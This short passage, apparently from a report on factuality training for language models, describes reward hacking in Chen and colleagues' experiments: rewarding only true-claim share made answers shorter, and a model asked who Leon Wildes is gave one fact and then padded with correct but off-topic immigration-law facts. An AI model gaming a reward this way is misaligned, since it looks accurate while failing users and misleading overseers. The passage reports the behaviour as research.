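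In long answers, a model can avoid errors by saying less or by changing the subject. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the share of true claims, responses became much shorter. In an early run that also rewarded detail, the model answered the question of who Leon Wildes is by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.
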